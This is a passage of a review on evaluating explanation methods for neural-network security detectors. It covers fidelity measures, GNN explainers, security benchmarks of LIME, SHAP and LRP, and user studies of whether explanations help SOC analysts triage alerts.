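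The names of the measures are also inconsistent. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses Fidelity+ for removing the explanation, which it relates to necessity, and Fidelity− for keeping it, which it relates to sufficiency. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) also calls fidelity+ "sufficiency". *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) prints the formulas the other way round, with Fidelity+ for keeping the explanation. A reader who sees only "fidelity 0.8" can't tell what the researchers removed or whether a high value is good.

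*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* also describes a combined measure, the characterization score:

$$\frac{2 \times \text{Fidelity}^{+} \times (1 - \text{Fidelity}^{-})}{\text{Fidelity}^{+} + (1 - \text{Fidelity}^{-})}.$$

The score that combines Fidelity+ and Fidelity− is high only if the explanation does well on both. Suppose removing the explanations changes every verdict, but keeping them alone preserves only 10% of the verdicts. Then Fidelity+ is 1, Fidelity− is 0.9 and the combined score is 0.18. An explainer that looks only for counterfactual sets can therefore score poorly, because those sets need not be sufficient to preserve the verdict.

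### Choosing among the measures

Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight published measures in this form. For example, the removal measure and a common version of the deletion curve both count a fall in the score in the explanation's favour, and differ only in the inputs they compare. Shanklin and colleagues don't think that one of these measures is right and the others are poor approximations of it.

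They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation consisting of servers R and S could mean that the score depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. In the example, the first claim is largely true but the second is mostly false. One can check an explanation only after deciding what it means, which depends on how it will be used.

One way to choose a measure is to consider what the explanation is about, which rules apply to it and what purpose it serves. A case study applies this approach to lending. A US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among factors such as credit history. The lender then tells the applicant which factors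 have the largest shares.

All three considerations favour a reference applicant who only just qualifies. The notice should explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. An example in the official guidance compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The notice should also help applicants see where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

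The considerations don't settle how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names the late payments and the credit applications. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

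Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this example, but it would fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one would then change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues show which choices need a justification but give no general rule for justifying them.

They don't discuss security, but the same approach can help there. Removal is the right test for an analyst who wants to know whether the alarm would have gone off without two servers in the input. Retention suits a developer who wants to know whether one event is enough to raise an alarm on an otherwise quiet machine. If a SOC shows its analysts numerical importance scores, faithfulness correlation is more relevant, because it tests whether the scores predict how much the detector's output changes when parts of the input are removed.

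### When the test resembles the method

Methods that remove inputs tend to do well in tests that do the same. Occlusion did best when Shreekumar and colleagues randomised the top-ranked features, and in Di Mauro and colleagues' experiment, rankings of edges usually did best when tested with the same kind of removal used to build them. Such results may show only that the method was designed to do what the test measures.

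Counterfactual sets are the extreme case. If the test counts changed verdicts and removes inputs the same way the search does, every set the search returns passes by definition, so a score of 100% is uninformative. The share of alarms for which the search finds a set and the size of those sets are more informative.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict importance scores, using explanations from existing methods as examples. They kept only examples that did well on ten faithfulness measures, and they also rewarded the network during training for a high faithfulness correlation. On 12 tasks with images, text and tables, its explanations had the best overall results on the same ten measures. Because this evaluation is circular by design, it shows that explanations can be optimised for the measures but can't show that the measures are the right ones.

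*DeepFaith* also proves that one explanation can be the best on all ten measures at once, which seems to contradict Shanklin and colleagues. The proof assumes that some set of importance scores orders the effects of all removals correctly, so that a larger total importance always goes with an effect at least as large. The detector with the servers P, Q, R and S violates this assumption. Removing P lowers the detector's score by 12 and removing R lowers it by only 2, so P would need a higher importance than R. But removing Q and R lowers it by 15, while removing P and Q lowers it by 14, so R would need a higher importance than P. No importance scores can meet both conditions. The proof is valid, but it doesn't apply to detectors whose inputs interact in this way.

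### Repairing the removal tests

Removal tests also share the problem that altered inputs may be unlike the training data. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) examined how much this affects tests of GNN explainers, using six collections of graphs, including molecules and artificial patterns. It added three artificial explainers to the real ones. "Truth" always selected the edges that people considered responsible, "Random" selected edges by chance, and "Inverse" favored the edges that were unimportant according to Truth.

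Inverse scored by far the highest for faithfulness on a collection of handwritten digits turned into graphs, and Random came first on one collection of artificial patterns. Truth scored only about 0.5 on all but one collection. These results are alarming but not conclusive, because the networks may not have used the edges that people considered responsible. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the usual measure cannot be used to distinguish between the two possibilities.

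Their remedy is to let the network adapt to the reduced graphs:

1. Use the explainer to rank the edges of every graph.
2. Remove the top 10% of edges from all the training and test graphs.
3. Train the network further on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
5. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on.

If accuracy falls even after the extra training, the removed edges contained information that the network could not replace. By this standard, many popular methods, including those based on gradients, were no better than Random. GNNExplainer did better than the gradient methods and occlusion, whereas Shokouhinejad and colleagues found the opposite for malware. The two studies used different graphs and different tests, so one can't tell which difference reversed the order.

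With the extra training, however, the test no longer examines the original network. If the sandbox's start time is removed, for example, the malware detector that relied on dates could learn to use the shutdown time instead. Its accuracy would stay high, and one would wrongly conclude that the start time never mattered. Amara and colleagues mention that, similarly, when edges are correlated, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. They also think the procedure takes too much computation for routine use, since every explainer needs its own rounds of training.

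A retrained detector can also recognise a graph's class from what is missing if the explainer always deletes, say, a network connection from malicious graphs and a file access from benign ones. Zheng and colleagues describe this leak as a known fault of ROAR, an earlier method for images that retrains the model after removing the pixels ranked most important.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) avoids retraining. Its test removes only a random part of the explanation at a time, which keeps the altered graph closer to the original, and averages the results. However, this can miss inputs that matter only in combination. A minimal counterfactual set changes the verdict only if the whole set is removed, so a test that removes just part of it and counts changed verdicts scores the set zero, the same as a set of irrelevant inputs.

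Zheng and colleagues raise two other objections. Some networks give unreliable outputs after even a small change, and removing even part of a large explanation changes the input a lot. Their method, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes a copy of the network on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share $\beta$. It then tests every explainer on this copy and never removes more than that share. Because the parts removed in training are random, they can't reveal the class, and the copy needs to be trained only once for all the explainers.

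The F-Fidelity paper tests whether its method ranks explainers correctly by adding increasing amounts of random noise to one explainer's results. The noisier versions should rank lower, and F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. This is good evidence that the method can detect when an explainer gets worse, but weaker evidence that it can compare two different explainers, since nobody knows their correct order.

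The limit on removal also weakens the retention test. Suppose an explanation contains 10 of a graph's 1,000 edges and $\beta$ is 10%. Testing whether those 10 edges are sufficient would require removing the other 990, but F-Fidelity removes at most 100 of them at a time. Like GInX-Eval, it also tests a copy of the detector that has been trained to handle missing inputs, and this copy may rely on different evidence than the detector that raised the alarm.

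### Faithful but useless, and useless but undetected

A perfect faithfulness score would not guarantee a helpful explanation. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can do well on one faithfulness measure and badly on another. It also proves that perfectly faithful explanations are completely uninformative for ordinary graph neural networks that are injective, meaning that they give different graphs different internal representations. Roughly speaking, every part of the graph has some effect in such a network, so a perfectly faithful explanation must include the whole graph. Explaining the verdict instead of the detector's exact score leaves more room for a short explanation, because many small effects never move the score across the threshold.

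The opposite failure can occur in graph neural networks (GNNs) that produce their own explanations. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that these explanations can be unrelated to how the network decides, even when the network is as accurate as possible. They also found that most faithfulness measures can miss the problem.

An explanation could pass tests that keep or delete the highlighted input and still omit the evidence behind the verdict. Suppose the first part of a detector examines the whole graph and then highlights one event, a login if the graph looks malicious and a logout if it looks benign. The second part receives only that event and gives the verdict. The explanation for every attack is then "login", although the evidence was elsewhere in the graph. Keeping only the login leaves the verdict malicious, and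 deleting it may change the verdict because the second part no longer gets its signal.

Azzolin and colleagues found that unfaithful explanations can arise naturally in training, and that someone can also plant them to hide a network's use of sensitive information. Their new measure reliably identified these explanations in both situations. A security operations center that is considering replacing its detector with a self-explaining one may therefore need more than the usual tests to check the explanations.

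### The first broad comparison in security

The most influential comparison of explanation methods for security detectors is *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, in which Warnecke, Arp and colleagues applied six methods to four systems that they had rebuilt from published research:

- Drebin+ detects malicious Android apps from features such as requested permissions. The data covered 129,013 apps.
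- Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features. The data covered 10,000 files.
- DAMD detects malicious Android apps from their raw code. The data covered 2,123 apps.
- VulDeePecker finds security flaws in source code. The data covered 39,757 short pieces of code.

Of the six methods, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only run the detector on altered inputs, while simple gradients (saliency maps), Integrated Gradients and LRP use the network's internals.

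The comparison used six criteria. The first, descriptive accuracy, is another name for the deletion curve. The researchers removed the top-ranked features, usually by setting them to zero, and measured the score of the original class. Sparsity means that most features get an importance close to zero. Completeness means that the method returns a usable explanation for every possible input, and stability means that it returns the same explanation for an input each time. The last two criteria were speed and robustness against manipulation.

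The table shows the area under the deletion curve for each system, where lower is better. The last two columns are averages over the four systems. "Overlap" is the share of top features that repeated runs on the same input had in common.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Overlap | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
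| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP did best overall, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend them to anyone with access to the network. Circularity is unlikely to explain this result, because a test that sets features to zero should have favoured LIME and SHAP, which also do so. However, the table doesn't include a random ranking, so it doesn't show how much of each decrease would have come from removing features at random.

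LEMNA did worse than LIME on all four systems. One of them, Mimicus+, is a reconstruction of the PDF detector on which LEMNA's developers had found it better than LIME. LEMNA combined three linear models in the new comparison instead of six, which may explain part of the difference. But it also did worse than LIME in most of Wei and colleagues' tests, so its original advantage doesn't seem to hold in general.

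LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can fail the completeness test because they need some of the altered copies of an input to fall into the other class. About 5% can be enough, but only 31% of the benign apps in Drebin+ reached that share. As a result, more than 65% of the whole data set had no usable explanation, and for one benign app SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero. Removing features rarely makes a benign app look malicious, which is also why counterfactual sets can't explain clean verdicts. A SOC that explains only alarms should have this problem less often.

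A SOC without access to the network's internals can train a copy on the detector's outputs and explain the copy instead. Warnecke and colleagues tried this with LRP. Explanations of the copy and the original shared about 70% of their top ten features for Drebin+ and 55% for Mimicus+. They consider this a good alternative to LIME and similar methods, but three to five of the ten features would still differ from those in an explanation of the detector itself.

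Later tests by Wei and colleagues support the original study's good results for LRP, and those by Shreekumar and colleagues support its finding that methods based on random changes are unstable. But the field has since moved to GNN detectors, which were not among the study's four systems, and none of its six methods returned a counterfactual set. Its recommendation of gradient-based methods also relies on a deletion test, the kind of test that GInX-Eval and F-Fidelity have since called into question.

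### Stability under small changes

An explanation method can give different results each time it is run on the same input. For DAMD, Warnecke and colleagues compared the top 50 features from repeated runs on the same app. LIME's lists had 4% of their features in common, LEMNA's 1.6% and SHAP's 0.7%. The apps could contain more than 500,000 instructions, and LIME and LEMNA each used only 500 altered copies, so most instructions were unlikely to get a reliable score.

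One can also test whether an explanation is stable by changing the input slightly. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* that changing a few edges of a graph can replace most of the edges in its explanation while the verdict stays correct. They warn that if this happened with a detector of malicious accounts, the explanation could shift to a malicious user's harmless contacts, and investigators might suspect the wrong people.

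An explanation can change and still be faithful, because the detector may reach the same verdict on the altered graph for a different reason. Perfect stability would also be a poor goal, since a method that always returned the same edge would achieve it.

An analyst can distinguish some of these cases by removing the listed edges and running the detector again. If the alarm stays on, the edges are not a counterfactual set, and the analyst knows to keep looking. If the alarm stops, the edges did matter to the detector, but an attacker may still have added them to draw attention away from the rest.

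## Do these explanations help analysts investigate an incident?

Researchers usually test explanations on the detector and seldom on the people meant to use them. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese searched 257 documents on security operations centres (SOCs) and found 55 papers with user studies. Only 14 of these made clear that all participants worked in a SOC.

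The evidence that explanations help analysts is limited. In one simulation, people judged alerts more accurately with some kinds of explanation than with others, and interviews show what analysts want. But most claims that explanations save time have not been tested with users.

### From the alert to the report

Mink and colleagues describe a workflow in which security tools send low-level alerts to a central system, which correlates and prioritises them. Practitioners then triage the alarms, deal with the real incidents and do any forensic work afterwards. Most SOCs divide the work into three tiers, which *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes as triage, incident response and threat hunting.

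In the example attack, the web server nginx started a shell, which wrote a library to disk and contacted an outside address. The alert might list only the start of the shell as a responsible event.

An analyst in triage has a few minutes to close the alert or pass it on. The list gives them one event to check instead of the whole log, but it doesn't show whether such an event is normal on this network. Moosmann and colleagues used a real alarm that a company's own vulnerability scanner had set off by testing machines for known weaknesses. If a neural network had raised that alarm, a list of the responsible connections would have looked just like an attacker's scan. The analysts who explained the alarm correctly did so by looking up the machine in a database of the company's equipment.

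If the alert is investigated, the shell is a good place to start, since the analyst can use the log to trace back from it to nginx and forward to the library and the outside address. Any list may still omit the attacker's entry point, because the detector may not have distinguished whatever made nginx start a shell from an ordinary web request. A set of events also has no order. The analyst can sort the events by time, but that doesn't fill the gaps between them.

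The smallest counterfactual set summarizes this attack particularly poorly because it contains only one of the three events. A sufficient set should contain all three, so it would be more useful.

Removing an event from the detector's input changes nothing on the computer, so responders who only stopped the shell would leave behind the library that the attacker had put on the disk to stay on the machine. Acting on everything in a list can also do harm. If a SOC had blocked all four domains in Pevný and Somol's example, its users would have lost embedded YouTube videos and the pictures on Wikipedia.

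Finally, someone has to write a report that justifies the decisions. Senior analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that they needed explanations they could trace and reproduce, with a record of which model produced them, when and in what configuration. Counterfactual sets work well for this, as long as the SOC also keeps the input, the threshold and the removal method. They document why the alarm went off, but the report's account of the attack sequence and damage must come from the logs.

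### What analysts say they want

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24: nine who did triage, eleven incident responders and four threat hunters or senior analysts. The interviewees wanted short summaries, recognisable warning signs such as a known malicious domain, and advice on what to do next. They rarely mentioned using detailed charts of feature contributions while working on an alert. This suggests that a short list of domains would suit them better than a long ranking of features. A domain name alone would not be enough, though, because they also wanted to know things such as whether earlier attacks had used it.

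The analysts also wanted to see how several alerts fit together. An analyst who receives two serious alerts has to work out whether they belong to the same attack. Removing inputs from one alert at a time can't show this, although an address that appears in both alerts' lists of important inputs would be a clue.

Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed ten people from one SOC two kinds of alert about network scanning. One came from a written rule that fires when a computer sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network, and the participants saw it both without an explanation and with the three most important features according to LIME and SHAP. They found both kinds of alert reasonably understandable and thought neither would be faster to analyse, but they thought the neural network's alerts required more knowledge and skill.

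Many of these participants wanted to know more about the model than LIME and SHAP could show them. Eriksson and Grov had expected the opposite and had planned to hide such details. Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees, by contrast, mostly considered the model's workings a distraction. The settings may explain part of the difference, since people who imagine working through a queue of alerts have less patience for detail than people discussing an unfamiliar detector in an interview.

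Analysts may like explanations that don't help them. Rastogi and colleagues found that participants would accept the output of a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One participant thought that extra information with an accuracy of 60% would still save time in about 60% of cases. That may be true of hints about where to look, but it would be a bad reason to rely on such information when closing alerts, because a convincing explanation that leads an analyst to dismiss a real attack does far more harm than a few wasted minutes.

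### What the tests measured

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) is the most direct test of counterfactual explanations. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four kinds of explanation. For each alert, they saw an AI system's recommendation and decided whether the threat was real. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand. Participants rated their own workload from 0 to 100, as shown in the table.

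| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
| counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

Counterfactual explanations led to more correct decisions than a confidence display or written reasons alone, but they took the longest and required the most effort. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. Each percentage is based on only 96 decisions, so the gap between counterfactuals and written reasons is about seven decisions.

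Every condition in the experiment included an explanation, so the results can't show whether any explanation was better than none. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the recommendations were wrong. If nearly all of them were right, anything that persuaded people to follow them would have improved decisions, even if people didn't understand the reasons.

These counterfactuals also did not come from removing parts of a neural network's input. The recommendations followed a fixed template. In a typical counterfactual, the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. A list with only the address would not have shown participants that it was a known threat, so they may have benefited more from that fact than from the counterfactual form.

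Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design advice preliminary. Participants' average trust ratings followed the same order as their accuracy, from 54 out of 100 with the confidence display to 78 with optional reasons. Rajhans calls this measure "trust calibration", but well-calibrated trust should be low when the system is wrong, and an average rating can't show whether it was.

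People in this simulation spent about 20 seconds on an alert, which is much faster than real triage. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts half an hour for six cases from their own SOC, an average of five minutes each, with their usual tools and no AI assistance. The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right, but gave the correct cause for only 22 of those 60. In one case, developers had caused the alarm with traffic that a special firewall rule allowed. Eleven analysts recognised it as a false alarm, but only one correctly explained why.

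The study didn't test any explanation method, but it suggests where one might help. Many participants complained about missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the equipment database. In one case with more than 31,000 logged events, a short list of the relevant ones could have spared them much of the search. A list would have helped less with the developers' traffic, because the reason lay in the company's internal rules and not in the traffic. The researchers also acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly.

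Suggesting the right background information seems to help people who are new to the work. *ContextBuddy* (2025) learns which information analysts look up and suggests it for new alerts. In a user study, its suggestions improved the accuracy of people who were not SOC analysts by 21.1% and cut their time by 24%. These gains came from added context, not from finding the inputs responsible for a verdict.

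### Time savings without a user test

Rastogi and colleagues report that analysts in a simulated SOC needed 3.3 minutes per alert when the explanations were adapted to their role, compared with 4.1 minutes when the explanations were simpler. They don't state how many analysts took part. The comparison also doesn't measure how much time explanations save over an alert with no explanation.

Other promised benefits have even less evidence behind them. Brauckhoff (2010), in *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection and Evaluation*, writes that automatically finding the flows behind an alarm cuts the time to resolve it from typically an hour to a few minutes. The evaluation covers the method's accuracy, its computing time and a calculated drop in "classification cost", but includes no test in which administrators resolved alarms with and without the method. Dhanuka and Rastogi name analysts' trust and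 triage speed as goals of PROVEX, but they left the analysts' dashboard for later. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that companies selling automated SOC software, such as Radiant Security and Dropzone AI, advertise large speedups, but these advertisements aren't user tests.

Some of these savings may be real. An explanation that takes five seconds to compute could easily save an analyst ten minutes of searching. It could also waste ten minutes if it leads the analyst to investigate a harmless domain, and we can't tell from the computing time which happens more often.

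### Explanations that look wrong and explanations that look right

A faithful explanation can look absurd. The table that Eriksson and Grov showed their participants listed a time to live of 254 as the second most important reason for an alert. The same value contributed to one of XSEC's false alarms. A network trained on artificial attacks may have learned to use this value because of the way someone generated the traffic. Analysts might reject the explanation as a mistake, even though the network did use the value.

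Analysts might also believe too much of an explanation. One participant praised LIME and SHAP for pointing out features that they would never have thought of checking. If such a feature reflects a pattern that also exists in real attacks, the analyst has learned something new, but if the pattern exists only in the training data, they will waste time looking for it elsewhere.

An unfaithful explanation can be more dangerous because nothing about it seems odd. Suppose a detector flags the nginx attack only because it happened at night, but an explainer lists the start of the shell. The analyst knows that web servers rarely need to start shells, and so concludes that the detector understands such attacks. The detector then misses the next attack, which happens at noon. Removing the shell's start from the input would have revealed the problem, because the alarm would have stayed on.

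Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, measured both faithfulness and plausibility on real alerts that the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology collected over 60 days in early 2022. Written rules had triggered the alerts, and people had labelled each group of alerts as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained a neural network on 16,000 examples to make the same distinction. When tested on 4,000 other examples, half of them important, the network misclassified 15.

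The SOC's analysts then named five features they considered essential for judging an alert. For 2,000 alerts, the researchers compared the analysts' choices with the five features that each explanation method ranked highest. They also measured faithfulness correlation. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for an input with its activity for a reference input, rather than searching through removals.

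| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Share of the analysts' five features found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.42 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 34% |

The more faithful methods also agreed better with the analysts, which suggests that the network had learned to use much the same features as they did. Integrated Gradients came last on both measures, although it had been one of the two best methods in Warnecke and colleagues' comparison.

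Agreement with the analysts, which the researchers call "reliability" and treat as validation, is a crude measure because the analysts named the same five features for every alert. If the network classified an alert as important for some other reason, a faithful explanation would score lower. A second measure of agreement, based on the size of the importance scores, is hardly usable. DeepLIFT's average was 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25, probably because the measure divides by the sum of the scores, and positive and negative scores nearly cancelled out in some explanations.

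A matching feature may also give the analyst very little information. One of the five is SCAS, a label that a clustering program sets to 1 for unusual groups of alerts and 0 for all others. According to Kalakoti and colleagues, one of LIME's explanations lists an SCAS value of at most 1.00 as a reason to call the alert important. Every alert meets that condition, so it cannot distinguish one alert from another, but the feature still counts as agreement with the analysts. The researchers did not test whether the explanations helped anyone at the SOC make decisions.

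### Explanations of false alarms

Explanations can reveal that a false alarm comes from a bad detector. In one case, a malware verdict turned out to be based on the start time of a sandbox, which nobody would mistake for evidence of an attack. A false alarm caused by the vulnerability scanner is harder to recognise, because the connections in the explanation would be real, relevant and typical of attackers. The explanation would be faithful and plausible, but it would lead an analyst who didn't know about the scanner towards the wrong decision.

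Collecting explanations over time could help by showing patterns that a single explanation can't. For example, if one domain appears in the explanations of hundreds of alarms that analysts later closed, a developer has good reason to check how the detector treats that domain.

Closing every future alarm whose explanation contains the domain would be risky, though, because the rest of the traffic may be enough to set off the alarm. A safer rule would be to remove the domain from the input, run the detector again and close the alarm only if the detector no longer flags the traffic. Even this rule would miss an attacker who had taken over the harmless domain.

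### Reporting fewer events in the first place

A detector that flags fewer harmless events would also reduce the analyst's work. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that researchers have instead rewarded detectors that flag more of them. Many detectors for provenance graphs report thousands of processes, files and addresses, and common scoring methods count most of these as correct.

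Three scoring rules are responsible. One counts everything within two steps of an attack node as malicious, another counts everything in the same batch of events, and the third counts everything that descends from the attack's source. Bilot, Pasquier and their colleagues, who developed *ORTHRUS*, went through DARPA's recordings by hand and identified the nodes that actually took part in the attacks. The table shows the number of malicious nodes under each rule and in this manual check.

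| Recording | All nodes | Within two steps | Same batch | Descendants | Manual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets, engagement 3 | 268,153 | 12,852 | 4,929 | 2,062 | 68 |
| Theia, engagement 3 | 699,295 | 25,362 | 51,098 | 35,794 | 118 |
| Cadets, engagement 5 | 3,111,378 | 20,524 | 717,783 | 401,065 | 123 |
| Theia, engagement 5 | 747,452 | 162,724 | 61,368 | 9,374 | 69 |

In the third row, the batch rule labels almost a quarter of all nodes as malicious. A detector could flag hundreds of thousands of harmless nodes there and still get an excellent score, but no analyst could check that many.

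ORTHRUS is meant to report only the few nodes that matter. Like KAIROS, the detector that PROVEX explains, it looks for events whose type it predicts badly. It then narrows down the result:

1. It sets the threshold at the largest error that occurred in a separate recording of harmless activity.
2. It divides the nodes above the threshold into two groups and reports only the more unusual group.
3. It traces causes and effects from these nodes through the graph to reconstruct the likely path of the attack.

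Bilot and Pasquier report that the first two steps found at least one node of every attack, with fewer false positives than the other detectors they tested. They consider this more important than finding every node, since an analyst can trace the attack from one correctly flagged node. The third step identifies more of the attack while keeping false positives low.

The ORTHRUS paper also says that analysts waste less time with the system. Its evaluation covered detection, the quality of the reported nodes, computing requirements, the settings and the contribution of each component. It didn't include analysts, so the time saving is an inference from the shorter output. The inference is reasonable, because a list of 100 nodes is quicker to read than a list of 10,000. How much time this saves would depend on how quickly an analyst can dismiss the harmless nodes.

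But like KAIROS, ORTHRUS doesn't show what made the events surprising. An explainer could add that, and testing 68 nodes would take far fewer queries than testing 4,929.

Bilot and Pasquier later tested much simpler detectors and found that one, Velox, matched ORTHRUS at detecting attacks with a fraction of the computation. Velox scores each event using only the text that describes its two nodes, such as a file path, a command line or a network address. Its alarms are also easier to explain, because no other event in the graph affects the error for a given event, so one only has to find out which part of the text mattered. However, Velox can't take into account who started the shell when it scores what the shell does next.

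Its success may be partly due to the data. Bilot and Pasquier point out that the harmless activity in DARPA's recordings is artificial and the attacks are conspicuous, and they ask whether the recordings are realistic enough. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, have since begun to evaluate such detectors on industry data.

### Explanations written by language models

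A language model could write a story for analysts who want one instead of a list. It can put the events in order, add what the organisation knows about the machines involved and connect several alerts. *OCR-APT* (2025), for example, combines a detector of unusual subgraphs with language models to reconstruct the story of an attack from a computer's logs.

A well-written narrative can contain errors that a list of events would not. Rastogi and colleagues use three log entries to illustrate the kind of narrative they recommend. Someone fails to log in as "admin", the user "admin" switches to the root account, which has full privileges, and a network tool called netcat connects to an outside address. The narrative describes these events as brute-force access (trying many passwords), followed by a gain in privileges and possible data theft, and assigns the attack to a technique from MITRE ATT&CK,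 a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

The technique is the Windows Command Shell, but the log entries come from programs used on Linux and similar systems. One failed password is also poor evidence of brute force, and none of the three entries records a successful login from the attacker's address. The story may still be roughly right, but a hurried reader would probably accept all of it because the unsupported parts read as smoothly as the rest.

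Different statements in a written explanation need different checks. If a sentence describes an event, the system can link it to the log entry so the analyst can look it up. If a sentence gives an event as the reason for the alarm, someone has to remove that event from the input and run the detector again. Neither check can confirm a statement about what the attacker wanted, so the text should mark it as an interpretation.

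*CORTEX* helps with the first kind of check. It divides triage among several language-model agents that take on analysts' roles and use software tools to retrieve evidence for their decisions. This evidence can show whether an alert is right or wrong, but not why the detector raised it. If a language model reads only the log, its explanation of the detector's reasons is a guess, even when it has good evidence about the attack.

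The written reasons in Rajhans's experiment also came from a language model. A template limited them to an observation, reasoning and a conclusion, which kept them short and uniform but was no check on their accuracy. Participants decided fastest with these texts, and less experienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically. Professionals were more hesitant to trust plain prose and preferred explanations they could manipulate. Several praised the counterfactual version because they could use it to test whether the system's logic matched their own.
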